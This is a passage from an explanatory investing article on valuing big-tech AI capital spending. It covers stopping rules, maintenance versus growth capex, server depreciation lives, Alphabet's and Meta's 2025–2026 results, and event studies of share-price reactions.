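A long purchase commitment can be worse than owning an asset nobody else wants, because the firm may still owe most of the payments when it decides to stop. Suppose a supplier offers to cut the price of the second stage from 60 to 50 if the firm signs at the start. The firm would then pay 20 + 50 = 70 whatever it learned. Signing would save 10 if the device caught on and waste 50 if it didn't, changing the bet's expected value from a gain of 14.5 to a loss of 17.5.

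The firm may have to sign a contract to reserve scarce capacity. If the contract kept the full price at 60 and charged 10 for cancellation, the expected cost would be 20 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 10 = 45, and the bet would still be worth 7.5. The firm could accept a cancellation fee of up to about 20.

On the October 2025 call, Li said Meta was forming partnerships that gave it "option value" for its future computing needs. In June 2026, Meta signed deals with the data-centre company Crusoe for about 1.6 gigawatts of AI computing power in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). A deal like this gives Meta an option if it can turn down capacity it doesn't need. If Meta must pay regardless, it has taken on an obligation, along with the supplier's risk of building too much. To tell which it is, an investor would need to check the minimum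 payments and cancellation terms.

### Why people keep spending

In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had already chosen one division to fund and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of a new $20 million. Students who saw the same bad results but hadn't made the original choice gave it about $9 million. Researchers call this tendency to put more money into one's own failing choice escalating commitment.

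Students spending imaginary money may not behave like directors, but some evidence comes from real organisations. In 1995, Staw and Ha Hoang found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after allowing for performance. The coaches may have seen qualities that the statistics didn't measure. Staw and two colleagues found in 1997 that California banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers left. This fits the idea that people defend their own decisions, although new managers also have a reason to blame losses on their predecessors.

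Adner and Levinthal cite Staw's work, but they think the structure of a company adds to the problem. A senior executive with a dozen projects can drop one fairly easily. The manager who runs that project may lose a job or a promotion, and often doesn't know what else the company could do with the money. The executive also usually relies on that manager for information. People at one technology firm used "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but that continued anyway.

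A firm is sometimes right to keep funding a platform that loses money. Android was still losing money in 2010, so a rule that required a profit by the fifth year would have ended it, while a rule based on the number of people using Android phones would have kept it going.

### Write the stopping rule

The formula gives the point at which to stop. When the firm in the example has spent the 20, that money is gone whatever it does next, so it should compare only the remaining 60 with the benefit of going on. It should continue if

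$$a \times 0.25 \times 700 > 60$$

which means that the chance of arrival has to be above about 34%. The firm started at 30%. If it spends the 20 and learns nothing, it should stop, because it went ahead only in the hope of good news. Project teams often treat an unclear result as a reason for another trial, and the team should have to show that the new trial is worth its cost.

A probability of 34% isn't much use as a rule by itself, since the team can always say 40%. The board needs facts that people can check, with at least one for each part of the calculation. For the device, it might write:

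| What the board checks | Stop after two years if |
|---|---|
| Is the platform coming? | All makers together sell fewer than 10 million devices a year |
| Is the firm's position improving? | Fewer than 40% of buyers still use the firm's device weekly after six months |
| Is the loss still likely? | A court ruling or a contract removes most of the expected loss |
| What will it cost to finish? | The remaining cost is above 105, the benefit at a 60% chance of arrival |
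| Is there a better alternative? | A supplier offers most of the benefit for much less |

The figures are only examples, but the choice of measure matters. A firm can increase its own sales by selling devices below cost, so sales are weak evidence that people want them. Getting people to wear a device every week for six months is harder. Tracking total sales by all makers also helps the firm judge whether the platform is coming separately from whether the firm itself is winning. If devices are selling well across all makers but nobody uses the firm's own, the threat is real and the project isn't reducing it. The firm should then consider renting from the winner.

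In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that in the worst case Meta would slow construction and grow into what it had built. That is part of a stopping rule, but he didn't say how much unused capacity, or how weak a return, would make Meta slow down. Without such a figure, an investor can't tell whether a company is following its plan or keeps changing it.

The rule should also end funding automatically on a set date, so that the team has to make the case for more. Otherwise, anyone who wants to end the project has to prove failure, which is close to impossible. Someone who didn't approve the original project should judge the team's case, and managers shouldn't sign contracts that run past the review date unless they can cancel them. The board can still overrule the rule, but it should have to record which estimate has changed and why.

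Adner and Levinthal recommend milestones and strict deadlines, but they warn that a firm may then waste what it learns from a failed project. The company behind the online game *Glitch* closed it in 2012, then turned the messaging tool its staff had built for themselves into Slack. A strict rule for when to stop work on the game would not have prevented the company from developing Slack. The board can end a project on the agreed date and let the team propose any new idea that came out of it as a separate investment, with its own baseline, budget and stopping date.

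## Read the accounts for growth and for upkeep

Investors can't see a board's forecasts or its stopping rule, so they judge the spending mainly from the published accounts. A firm reports how much it spent on servers and buildings, but seldom how much of that it needed just to keep its existing customers. Analysts therefore try to divide capex themselves into maintenance capex, which keeps profit at its present level, and growth capex, which adds to it. If a firm generates 100 of cash a year before capex and spends 60 on capex, of which 20 is maintenance, its owners could stop expanding and take out 80 a year. If all 60 is maintenance, they could take out only 40.

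Replacing a worn-out server is maintenance, and so is matching a rival's chatbot to stop customers from leaving. Past accounts are a fair guide to how often servers wear out, but not a reliable way to predict how much a new rival will force the firm to spend.

### Owner earnings

Buffett, in *Warren Buffett’s 1986 Shareholder Letter*, proposed a measure he called owner earnings:

Owner earnings = reported earnings + depreciation and other non-cash charges − maintenance capex

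Owner earnings are reported earnings plus depreciation, minus the yearly amount the business needs to "fully maintain its long-term competitive position and its unit volume", a phrase quoted in GuruFocus' *In Search of Investment Wisdom*. Depreciation is added back because it reflects money the firm spent in earlier years. A firm that reports earnings of 50 after depreciation of 20, and needs to spend 30 a year to maintain that position and volume, has owner earnings of 40.

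Buffett attacked the "cash flow" figures in Wall Street reports, which added back depreciation without subtracting the cost of replacing the assets. He thought most managers needed to spend more than depreciation to hold their position over the long run, and gave the oil companies of the time as an example. He admitted that the maintenance figure had to be a guess.

The guess is manageable for a sweet shop but much harder when the threat is new, because nobody knows how much the firm must spend to keep its competitive position. For Alphabet's third quarter of 2026, Rijo reports net income of $26.5 billion, after $8.4 billion of depreciation and $9.0 billion of non-cash losses on shareholdings. Adding those back gives $43.9 billion. The $8.6 billion Alphabet paid staff in stock is not added back, because it dilutes the other shareholders. Owner earnings were therefore $35.5 billion if Alphabet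 could have held its position by spending only as much as its depreciation, and minus $7.5 billion if it needed all $51.4 billion of its capex to avoid losing customers.

Anyone who picks a figure between those two is forecasting what would happen without the spending. Calculating owner earnings is useful because the analyst has to write that forecast down, but the calculation doesn't help to make it.

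### Estimating upkeep from past sales

In their 2001 book *Value Investing*, Bruce Greenwald, a professor at Columbia Business School, and three co-authors tried to calculate maintenance capex instead of guessing it. The analyst divides the firm's property, plant and equipment by its sales for each of the past five years and averages the ratios. Multiplying that average by this year's increase in sales gives growth capex, and the rest is maintenance capex.

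Suppose a firm has usually needed 50 of equipment for every 100 of sales. If its sales rise from 200 to 220, it needs 10 of growth capex. If it spends 30 in total, the other 20 is maintenance. This method is sensible for a restaurant chain, where a new branch needs about as much equipment as the old ones and fills up within months.

Suppose the same firm spends another 15 on AI servers to stop customers from leaving. Sales still rise by 20, so the calculation correctly puts maintenance at 35. But it would also give 35 if the firm had wasted the 15, or had spent it on a data centre that will bring in new customers next year, because it counts any spending that doesn't raise sales this year as maintenance.

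A rough calculation for Alphabet shows how badly this method can fail during a building boom. At the end of 2024, Alphabet had about $171 billion of property and equipment after depreciation, and its revenue that year was $350 billion, a ratio of 49 cents of property and equipment per dollar of revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $25.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $101 billion at an annual rate. At the 2024 ratio, that growth would need about $50 billion of capex. Alphabet spent $160 billion over the four quarters to September, so the other $110 billion would count as maintenance, more than three times its current depreciation.

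Greenwald's full method uses equipment at its original cost and a five-year average, which would shift some of the $110 billion to growth. The main problem would remain, because the old ratio doesn't reflect how Alphabet's business is changing. Much of the money went into data centres that have not opened yet, and renting out AI computing takes more equipment per dollar of revenue than selling search advertisements does.

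### Return on newly invested capital

Another approach is to measure what new investment earned without separating growth from upkeep. The return on newly invested capital is the increase in yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital the firm added to get it. A firm that invests 100 and raises its yearly profit by 15 has earned 15%, which is good if its investors require 10%.

"Increase" here means an increase over last year, but the return depends on the increase over what profit would have been without the spending. In the first example of defensive spending, a firm spent 20 a year to keep its profit at 100 when it would otherwise have fallen to 70. Its measured return was zero or worse, although the spending left it 10 a year better off. The same error can also overstate the return. If profit from a firm's old business would have grown by 15 anyway, a worthless investment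 of 100 appears to earn 15%.

An analyst can also make Alphabet's spending look mediocre or excellent, without misstating any figure, by choosing which year's capex to measure the return against. Operating income in the third quarter was about $9.3 billion higher than a year earlier, but a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced the earlier figure. Excluding the fine, the increase was $5.8 billion, which is about $23 billion a year, or roughly $19 billion after tax. That is a 12% return on the $160 billion of capex in the latest four quarters. Since a data centre takes time to open, it is arguably fairer to use capex from the four quarters before that, which was about $78 billion and gives a return of 25%.

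### What AI revenue has to cover

Wang and Chen propose a test that looks at AI alone. Each year,

$$\text{AI revenue} \ge \frac{\text{capex}}{L} + \text{running costs} + rK$$

where $L$ is the useful life of the equipment in years, $r$ is the cost of capital and $K$ is the capital invested. Suppose a firm spends 50 on AI servers that cost 5 a year to run, and its investors require 10%. If the servers last five years, it needs 10 a year to replace what it spent, 5 to run them and 5 for its investors.

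| Useful life | Capex per year of life | Running costs | Cost of capital | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 8.3 | 5 | 5 | 18.3 |
| Five years | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Three years | 16.7 | 5 | 5 | 26.7 |

The test is slightly too strict for a single purchase, because it charges 10% on the full 50 every year even as the firm recovers its money. Revenue of 18.2 a year for five years, or 25.1 a year for three, would be enough to give investors their 10%.

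A more serious problem for defensive spending is that prevented losses don't count as AI revenue. Suppose the servers bring in 14 a year, 6 short of the 20 required. If they also prevent a loss of 8 a year in the firm's older business, the firm is 2 a year better off. But suppose they prevent nothing, and 3 of the 14 came from customers who would otherwise have bought the firm's older product at the same profit. The shortfall is then 9. The test works for both purposes only if the analyst adds prevented losses to AI revenue and subtracts the profit that AI took from the firm's other products.

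Wang and Chen accept that cloud companies' capital spending is partly defensive, but warn that it can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. They want investors to ask whether the spending adds cash flow or "merely preserves competitive position". They are right that defensive spending can waste money, but "merely" undervalues it when it costs less than the loss it prevents.

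### How long a server lasts

In the table, shortening the servers' life from five years to three raises the revenue needed by a third. Each firm chooses the server life it uses in its accounts, subject to its auditors, and the large cloud companies have mostly chosen longer lives. Alphabet depreciated servers over three years until the end of 2020, then over four years, and has used six since 2023. The move to six years cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion without saving any cash.

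Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticized this practice in November 2025. He argued that companies buying chips on a product cycle of two to three years should not be assuming longer useful lives for their equipment. He estimated that the large AI spenders would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, replied that its customers' accounting lives of four to six years matched how long they used the chips, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Michael Intrator, who runs the computing-rental company CoreWeave, said that after a contract for some Nvidia H100 chips, which launched in 2022, expired, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies profit when people believe that chips last, but a new contract at nearly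 the old price is better evidence than an accounting policy.

Burry also infers the useful life of a chip from the product cycle. If a new van model comes out every two years, a courier can keep using its old vans, though they would rent for less. Google says its latest chip for running AI models gives 80% more performance per dollar than the one before (מנדזיצקי, 2026, *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*). A buyer who could get either would pay at most 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%, of the original price for an unused chip of the older kind. If the generations came two years apart, a company using a six-year life would still have the old chip in its accounts at 67%, a gap of 11 points, which isn't enormous. If a second such improvement took another two years, the gap would almost close, with the buyer paying at most 31% and the accounts showing 33%. If it came after only one more year, the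 accounts would show 50% and the gap would widen to 19 points.

The arithmetic only applies, though, if buyers can get the new chip, and in 2026 they often could not. In July, Zuckerberg described offers well above what Meta had paid for its capacity, which are consistent with a market in which even older equipment is scarce.

The companies disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. That same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years for much the same kind of equipment, while Alphabet has stayed at six.

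The evidence so far suggests that the chips last longer than two or three years. But the chips that have proved durable date from years when companies bought far fewer of them. Those bought in 2026 won't be three years old until 2029, and by then computing power may not be scarce. Investors can still estimate how much the assumed life affects profit. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, according to its finance chief's remarks in Fitzgerald. If the same share applied to all $160 billion of its capex over the last four quarters, Alphabet bought $104 billion of such equipment. Depreciation on that is $17 billion a year over six years and $35 billion over three. The difference is about 11% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income.

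If servers last three years rather than six, Alphabet has to replace them twice as often, which doubles the cash it spends on maintenance capex as well as the depreciation it reports.

### Alphabet's cloud business

Of Alphabet's AI spending, the part that goes to capacity it sells to other companies looks most like growth spending, because purely defensive spending would have kept revenue flat. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter to $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

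Cloud also does well on a version of the payback test. The rise in its operating income is worth $30 billion a year, after running costs and depreciation on equipment already in use. Even if all $160 billion of recent capex were charged to Cloud, including the servers that Google uses for search, investors requiring a 10% return would need $16 billion a year.

Some of that growth didn't come from capex, however. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install in their own data centres. Rijo quotes Alphabet calling these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth". Google counts the systems it sells as inventory, not capex, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. An analyst who divides all of Cloud's growth by capex therefore overstates what Google's data centres earned. The sales may also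 be less regular than rent, because a customer who buys one system doesn't have to buy another next quarter.

The segment's costs are incomplete too. Cloud and Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, had combined operating income of $50.3 billion, but Alphabet as a whole had only $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference includes losses on experimental businesses, head-office costs and the development of Alphabet's general AI models, which it doesn't charge to either segment. If Cloud had been charged half of the difference, its margin would have been about 20% instead of 36%, which is still respectable.

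Depreciation will also rise as new assets come into use. If buildings last 20 years on average and servers six, the $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent in the third quarter will eventually add about $1.6 billion to quarterly depreciation. Four such quarters would add $6.5 billion, compared with third-quarter depreciation of $8.4 billion. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the analyst Thomas Monteiro, who thinks AI spending has begun to reduce profit as well as cash. Operating income was $2.6 billion below what analysts expected and slightly lower than in the second quarter. Monteiro is probably right about the direction, but depreciation rose by only $2.8 billion from a year earlier, while Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion.

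About 100 customers use Google's chips, according to מנדזיצקי, including Apple and the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading. Anthropic, which Google partly owns, is another. Alphabet had $567.7 billion of signed but undelivered orders at the end of September, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. That includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Leaving out Crux reduces the total by only 3%. Anthropic's share matters much more, because sales to a company the seller has funded are harder to interpret as evidence of real demand.

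Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if a tenant stops paying. These guarantees don't count as capex and may never cost Alphabet anything. They would be most likely to do so in a glut of computing capacity, when Alphabet would also have too few customers for its own servers.

The $924 billion of purchase commitments covers chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, so not all of it is for AI. If the signed orders earned Cloud's current margin of 36%, serving them would cost about $360 billion. Most of the $924 billion therefore depends on customers who have not signed yet, or on Google's own products. The commitments are a bet on continued growth and could also be a bet on defending search, but the total does not show how much is for each.

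Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion is less informative than it looks because it includes a $5.2 billion payment of the European fine over Android and $3.2 billion spent on inventory. Without them, it would have been close to zero. Operating cash flow was $42.3 billion, which would cover upkeep many times over if upkeep is anywhere near depreciation, but would not cover it if upkeep is nearer to $51 billion.

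### AI answers in search

Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.4 billion. Gerut reports that analysts had expected 15% growth in the third quarter. Many of them fear that AI is weakening the business from within.

After the first quarter, the research firm Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* took the opposite view. It argued that AI companies would also have to sell advertising because answers alone aren't profitable. That is a good reason to doubt that a free chatbot can undercut Google for ever, but a rival that sells advertising also competes for Google's advertisers. Two quarters later, the growth rate that supported the headline had fallen by more than a third.

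Google's number of searches grew at the fastest rate in five years. Its business chief, Philipp Schindler, gave several reasons why revenue had not kept up. Exchange rates had moved against it. The European Union had ended a customs exemption for small parcels, which hurt Asian sellers who advertise on Google, and advertisers had moved spending forward to June for the football World Cup. He also said that AI Mode, which lets people search by conversing with an AI model, earned less per query than ordinary search. Google didn't say how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

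Duane Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that all but one of Google's explanations are temporary. The parcel rule is permanent, but after a year it will apply in both periods that investors compare, so it will stop slowing growth. The exception is AI Mode, whose effect could grow if more people use it.

The quarterly filing helps somewhat in choosing between the explanations. Paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price per click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks. Exchange rates can't explain that, because they affect the dollar value of a click, not the number of clicks. Fewer advertisements from Asian sellers might explain some of it, as might people reading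 an AI answer and leaving without clicking on anything.

Schindler defended AI Mode by saying that most of its queries are incremental, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. Google's revenue can fall even if this is true. Suppose Google handles 100 ordinary searches that earn 1 each. AI Mode then answers 30 queries that earn 0.2 each, of which 12 replace ordinary searches and 18 are new. Most of the AI Mode queries are incremental, but Google's revenue falls from 100 to 88 + 6 = 94.

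In general, revenue falls when the percentage of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary searches is higher than AI Mode's revenue per query, measured as a percentage of ordinary search's. Here the percentages are 40% and 20%. If Google could raise AI Mode's revenue per query to half that of an ordinary search, its total would be 88 + 15 = 103. Google hopes to do something like this and is showing advertisements in AI Mode outside the United States for the first time. מנדזיצקי reports Google's claim that people already click on sponsored products there about as often as on unpaid results. Some of the shortfall may therefore exist only because Google has not yet put many advertisements in AI Mode.

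Even the fall from 100 to 94 doesn't prove that AI Mode was a mistake, because Google's accounts would be the same whether AI Mode had raised revenue or lowered it. If the 12 displaced searches would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, Google would have earned 88 without AI Mode, so AI Mode added 6 before its costs. If they would otherwise have been ordinary Google searches, Google would have earned 100, so AI Mode reduced revenue by 6.

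Google could test whether AI Mode keeps users from leaving by withholding it from a random group and counting how many leave. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could compare countries where Google introduced AI Mode at different times. The faster growth in queries is some evidence that people are not leaving Google, but this may be because the defence worked or because the threat was never very large.

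The cost of defending search is easier to estimate. Suppose Google devotes $60 billion of a year's capex to search, with the same mix of servers and buildings as before. Depreciation would be about $7.5 billion a year and the cost of capital $6 billion, before electricity and staff. Google's search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year, and losing some of it would reduce costs only slightly. The spending would therefore break even if it prevented a loss of just over 5% of search revenue. That threshold is low, which may be why Google's executives worry so little about overspending on AI in search.

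But Google can't defend search with one year's capex. If it spent $60 billion every year for five years, the yearly charge under Wang and Chen's method would reach about $68 billion, and the spending would have to prevent a loss of 27% of search revenue. People reasonably disagree about whether AI threatens more than a quarter of Google's search business, though few would dispute that it threatens 5%.

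By the third quarter of 2027, exchange rates, the parcel rule and the World Cup should explain much less. If queries are still growing quickly while paid clicks lag, despite far more advertising in AI Mode, the fear of displacement will look much better founded. A recovery in clicks would support Schindler's view, but it would not show how many users Google had kept by offering AI answers, so the defensive return would remain an estimate.

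### Signs to look for

No single ratio separates growth from upkeep, and a firm's choice of what to publish can mislead as much as the numbers. On the October call, Google's chief executive opened by reporting the fastest growth in queries for five years, while the earnings release left out the slowdown in paid clicks. Alphabet did not hide the slowdown, since the release said more detail would follow and the full filing has the same date.

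Segment reporting has similar limits. Meta reports Reality Labs separately, so investors can see its losses, but Alphabet includes its spending on AI answers in Google Services, along with the other costs of search and YouTube. When businesses share AI models, any way of dividing costs between them is partly arbitrary, so combining the costs doesn't prove that a company is hiding a failure. Investors have more reason to worry when a company changes the split just as a business starts to do badly and doesn't restate the earlier figures.

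Margins can also fall for a good reason. Google Cloud expected pressure on its fourth-quarter margin because it was renting extra computing power, including from SpaceX, until its own was ready. The renting suggests that demand exceeded its own capacity.

| What to check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | Much of the growth comes from companies the firm has funded or guaranteed | Young customers need finance before they have revenue of their own | Cash paid by customers with no such links |
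| Prices | The price of computing falls faster than its cost | The firm is offering a discount for long contracts | The return expected on the newest data centres |
| Margins | They fall as capex rises | New sites have costs before they are full, or the firm is renting capacity to meet demand | Margins at sites that have been open for two years |
| Retention | Existing customers spend less each year | They have finished a large one-off project, or need less computing for the same work | Spending by customers who joined in the same year |
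| Segment disclosure | Costs move out of the segment that management praises | Several products now share the same models and servers | Earlier years restated on the new basis |
| Definition of success | Management stops discussing revenue and talks about users or queries | A new product needs users before it can earn much | The old measure published beside the new one, with a date for reaching a profit |

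## Weigh what share prices say

It is hard to tell from a share price how investors judge a spending plan, because technology firms usually publish their capital spending forecasts within an hour or so of their revenue and profit, and the price reacts to all of this news together. People often cite share prices as a quick test because they move within minutes of news that may take years to affect the accounts.

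### How an event study works

Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement with an event study, which measures how far a share moved beyond what the movement of the whole market explains. The difference is called the abnormal return:

$$\text{Abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's return on the day and $R_m$ is the market's. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share normally moves with the market. *Retail Investor Horizon and Earnings Announcements* (2025) estimates them from a period that ends 46 days before each earnings report, so that the report can't affect them. If $\alpha$ is zero, $\beta$ is 1.2 and the market falls 2%, the share should fall 2.4%. If the share falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2.6%.

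A simpler version subtracts the market's return from the share's return. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) does this and assigns news published after the stock market closes to the next trading day. Alphabet published its third-quarter results on the evening of Wednesday 28 October 2026, so the relevant day is Thursday. Its main class of shares fell 12.6% that day and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3%, according to the Associated Press article *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The abnormal return was therefore about −12.3%. This slightly understates the reaction, because Alphabet's own fall pulled down the index, which would otherwise have risen.

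It can be hard to choose which days an event study should cover. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen adoption figures and outside analyses, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A study of the release date alone would have missed most of the reaction.

A single abnormal return is also noisy. If a share typically moves 2% a day for company-specific reasons, a 1% move after an announcement is weak evidence that investors reacted to it. Averaging the returns from 400 unrelated announcements reduces the noise to about 0.1%, so an average move of 1% is unlikely to be chance. The method works poorly for the large AI companies because there are few of them and they report in the same week, so their returns are related.

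### Announcements of capex and research

McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 658 capital spending announcements by American companies between 1975 and 1981. They counted a budget as an increase if it was higher than the previous one. They then compared the share's return over the day the news appeared and the day before with a normal two-day return.

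| Announcement | Number | Two-day return | Normal two-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial firm raises capex | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% |
| Industrial firm cuts capex | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% |
| Utility raises capex | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Utility cuts capex | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% |

Investors in industrial firms welcomed higher spending and disliked cuts. For utilities, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This makes sense if regulators set prices so that utilities earn only the return investors require, because another power station then adds nothing to the value of the shares.

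About a third of the industrial firms published other news on the same day. Excluding them made little difference, with returns of +1.30% for budget increases and −1.75% for cuts. The type of spending mattered more. Shares fell 0.55% when firms raised budgets mainly for exploration, mostly for oil and gas. McConnell and Muscarella suggest that these firms may have been investing too much, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from one subgroup.

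The new projects alone probably don't explain the gains at industrial firms. The typical change in budget was less than 1% of the value of the firm's shares, while the shares gained about 1% more than normal. To justify that gain, the projects would have to be worth at least twice what they cost. Investors probably inferred something else too, such as good opportunities in later years or strong current earnings. McConnell and Muscarella couldn't rule out the earnings explanation, although they argue that it should have applied to utilities as well.

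In a similar 1990 study, Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger examined 95 announcements of increases in research spending. Share prices rose by an average of about 1.4% over two days, and investors reacted positively even when the firm's earnings had fallen. But the gains were at high-technology firms, while low-technology firms had negative abnormal returns. Investors apparently considered whether the firm was likely to make good use of the research.

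When a firm announces an increase in its research budget, its rivals' shares tend to fall. *The Wealth Effects of Announcements of R&D Expenditure Increases* (1994) found this across 114 announcements. This suggests that investors expect one firm's spending to make its competitors worse off. Executives rely on the same effect when they argue that their firm must spend to keep up.

### Why good announcements can precede poor returns

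In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, a 2003 working paper published in a journal in 2004, Titman, Wei and Xie studied how shares performed in the years after firms invested. They divided each firm's capex as a share of sales by the firm's average for the previous three years and subtracted 1, so a firm that had doubled its rate of spending scored 1. They sorted about 1,635 firms a year into five groups by this score and followed their shares from 1973 to 1996.

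After adjusting for company size, valuation and past returns, the two groups that had invested least beat the two that had invested most by 0.168% a month, or about 2% a year. The gap lasted for five years. The gap was 0.227% a month among firms with high cash flow and 0.078% among the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. It was also larger among firms with little debt.

Titman and colleagues think that some managers invest to build an empire and that investors are slow to notice. The gap in returns disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when hostile takeovers were common and a manager who wasted money could lose control of the company. Lower risk could also explain the gap, without any mistake by investors. Safe firms can raise money cheaply, so they may invest more, and their shareholders accept lower returns. But about 24% of the first year's gap arose in the 12 trading days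 around earnings reports, only about 5% of the year's trading days. A difference in risk should have produced a gap spread more evenly over the year, so at least part of the gap seems to come from investors' disappointment with earnings.

These findings are compatible with the positive reactions in the earlier study because the two studies measure different things. The announcement return shows how investors reacted in the first two days, and later returns show whether they were too optimistic. A share might rise 1% on the news and then lag by 1.3% a year, the average shortfall for firms that invested heavily. The samples also differ. Firms can choose to publicise the plans they expect investors to like, while the later study covers every firm with suitable data, including those that announced nothing.

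Research spending seems to have the opposite pattern. *An Examination of Long-Term Abnormal Stock Returns and Operating Performance* (2004) covers 8,313 large, unexpected increases in firms' research budgets between 1951 and 2001. The firms' shares and profits both did unusually well in the following years. Large spending increases are therefore not always wasteful, and platform spending includes both research and capex.

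Meta's capex averaged roughly 27% of revenue from 2023 to 2025 and reached about 54% in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would give Meta a score of about 1. Its founder's voting control also rules out a hostile takeover, so Meta resembles the firms that had weak later returns. But an average shortfall of 1% or 2% a year across hundreds of firms is a poor predictor of one company's returns.

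### A study of AI capex

The closest thing to an event study of the current boom is *AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University. It covers quarterly reports by five very large American technology firms from 2019 to 2025, and separates the effect of capex forecasts from the effect of unexpectedly good or bad earnings. Abnormal returns were higher when a firm cut its forecast than when it kept the forecast unchanged or left it unclear. Neither raising the forecast nor describing the spending as AI-related had a reliable effect.

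Investors in these technology firms liked spending cuts, whereas investors in the industrial firms of the 1970s disliked them. The technology investors may have thought their firms were close to building too much. But the sample has at most 140 quarterly reports, and cuts were probably rare, so one or two days of large price moves could account for the result. The finding on increases is more useful because it contradicts the common claim that investors punish a firm whenever it raises its AI budget.

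### Meta from 2022 to 2026

Meta's shares fell 24.6% on 27 October 2022. The company had forecast that its expenses would rise from about $86 billion that year to between $96 billion and $101 billion in 2023, and that losses at Reality Labs would grow significantly. It had also just reported a second consecutive fall in quarterly revenue. Investors would probably have sold the shares after either piece of news, so it's impossible to tell from the price alone how much of the fall each caused.

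Meta's shares rose 23.3% on 2 February 2023, after it cut its forecast of 2023 expenses by $5 billion and its capex forecast by about $4 billion. The rise added about $90 billion to its market value, and one year's savings can explain only a tenth of that. Even saving $5 billion every year forever would be worth about $50 billion before tax, at a 10% discount rate. Meta had also reported better revenue than analysts expected and announced a $40 billion share buyback.

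Meta was still pursuing the metaverse during this recovery, which people sometimes describe as a reward for giving up on it. Reality Labs' operating loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023, when the shares nearly tripled. Meta's revenue grew by 16% in 2023, after falling slightly in 2022. Investors were evidently willing to own a company with growing headset losses once its advertising business was growing again and it had cut costs elsewhere.

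Meta's October 2025 results are a better test of how investors react to spending, because most of the other news was good. Revenue rose 26% to about $51 billion, above the $49.5 billion analysts expected, according to the Associated Press' *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). A tax charge cut earnings to $1.05 a share, but without it they would have been $7.25, above the expected $6.72. Meta also warned that its costs would grow much faster in 2026. The shares fell 11.3% the next day, 10 percentage points more than the market, and the cost forecast is the most likely reason.

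Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* kept its estimate of Meta's value at $850 a share, well above the market price. Its analyst thought investors doubted Meta's AI spending because they remembered how much the company had lost on Reality Labs. If so, part of the fall in Meta's share price reflected its managers' record, and the shares of a firm with a better record might have fallen less on the same budget.

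Three months later Meta forecast 2026 capex of $115 billion to $135 billion, up from about $72 billion in 2025, and its shares rose 10%. Interactive Brokers attributes the share price rise to evidence that AI was already improving Meta's ad targeting. Meta had also forecast strong first-quarter revenue and said its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025.

### The results of October 2026

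News reports said that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, Amazon's fell about 7% and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Only Alphabet's figure is a full day's move. The other two are from after the market closed, when few people trade, and neither move lasted. Amazon closed just 1.4% lower on a day when the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, according to the Associated Press's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026), so its abnormal return was slightly positive. Microsoft ended Thursday slightly down, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

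After-hours trading has both overstated and understated falls in share prices. Amazon fell more than 10% after hours in February 2026 when it announced its $200 billion capex plan, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026), but CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets See Divergence in Big Tech* puts the fall at 5.5%. Meta's fall in October 2025 grew from 7.7% after hours to 11.3% by the next day's close.

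| Results | Share price | S&P 500 | Spending news | Other news |
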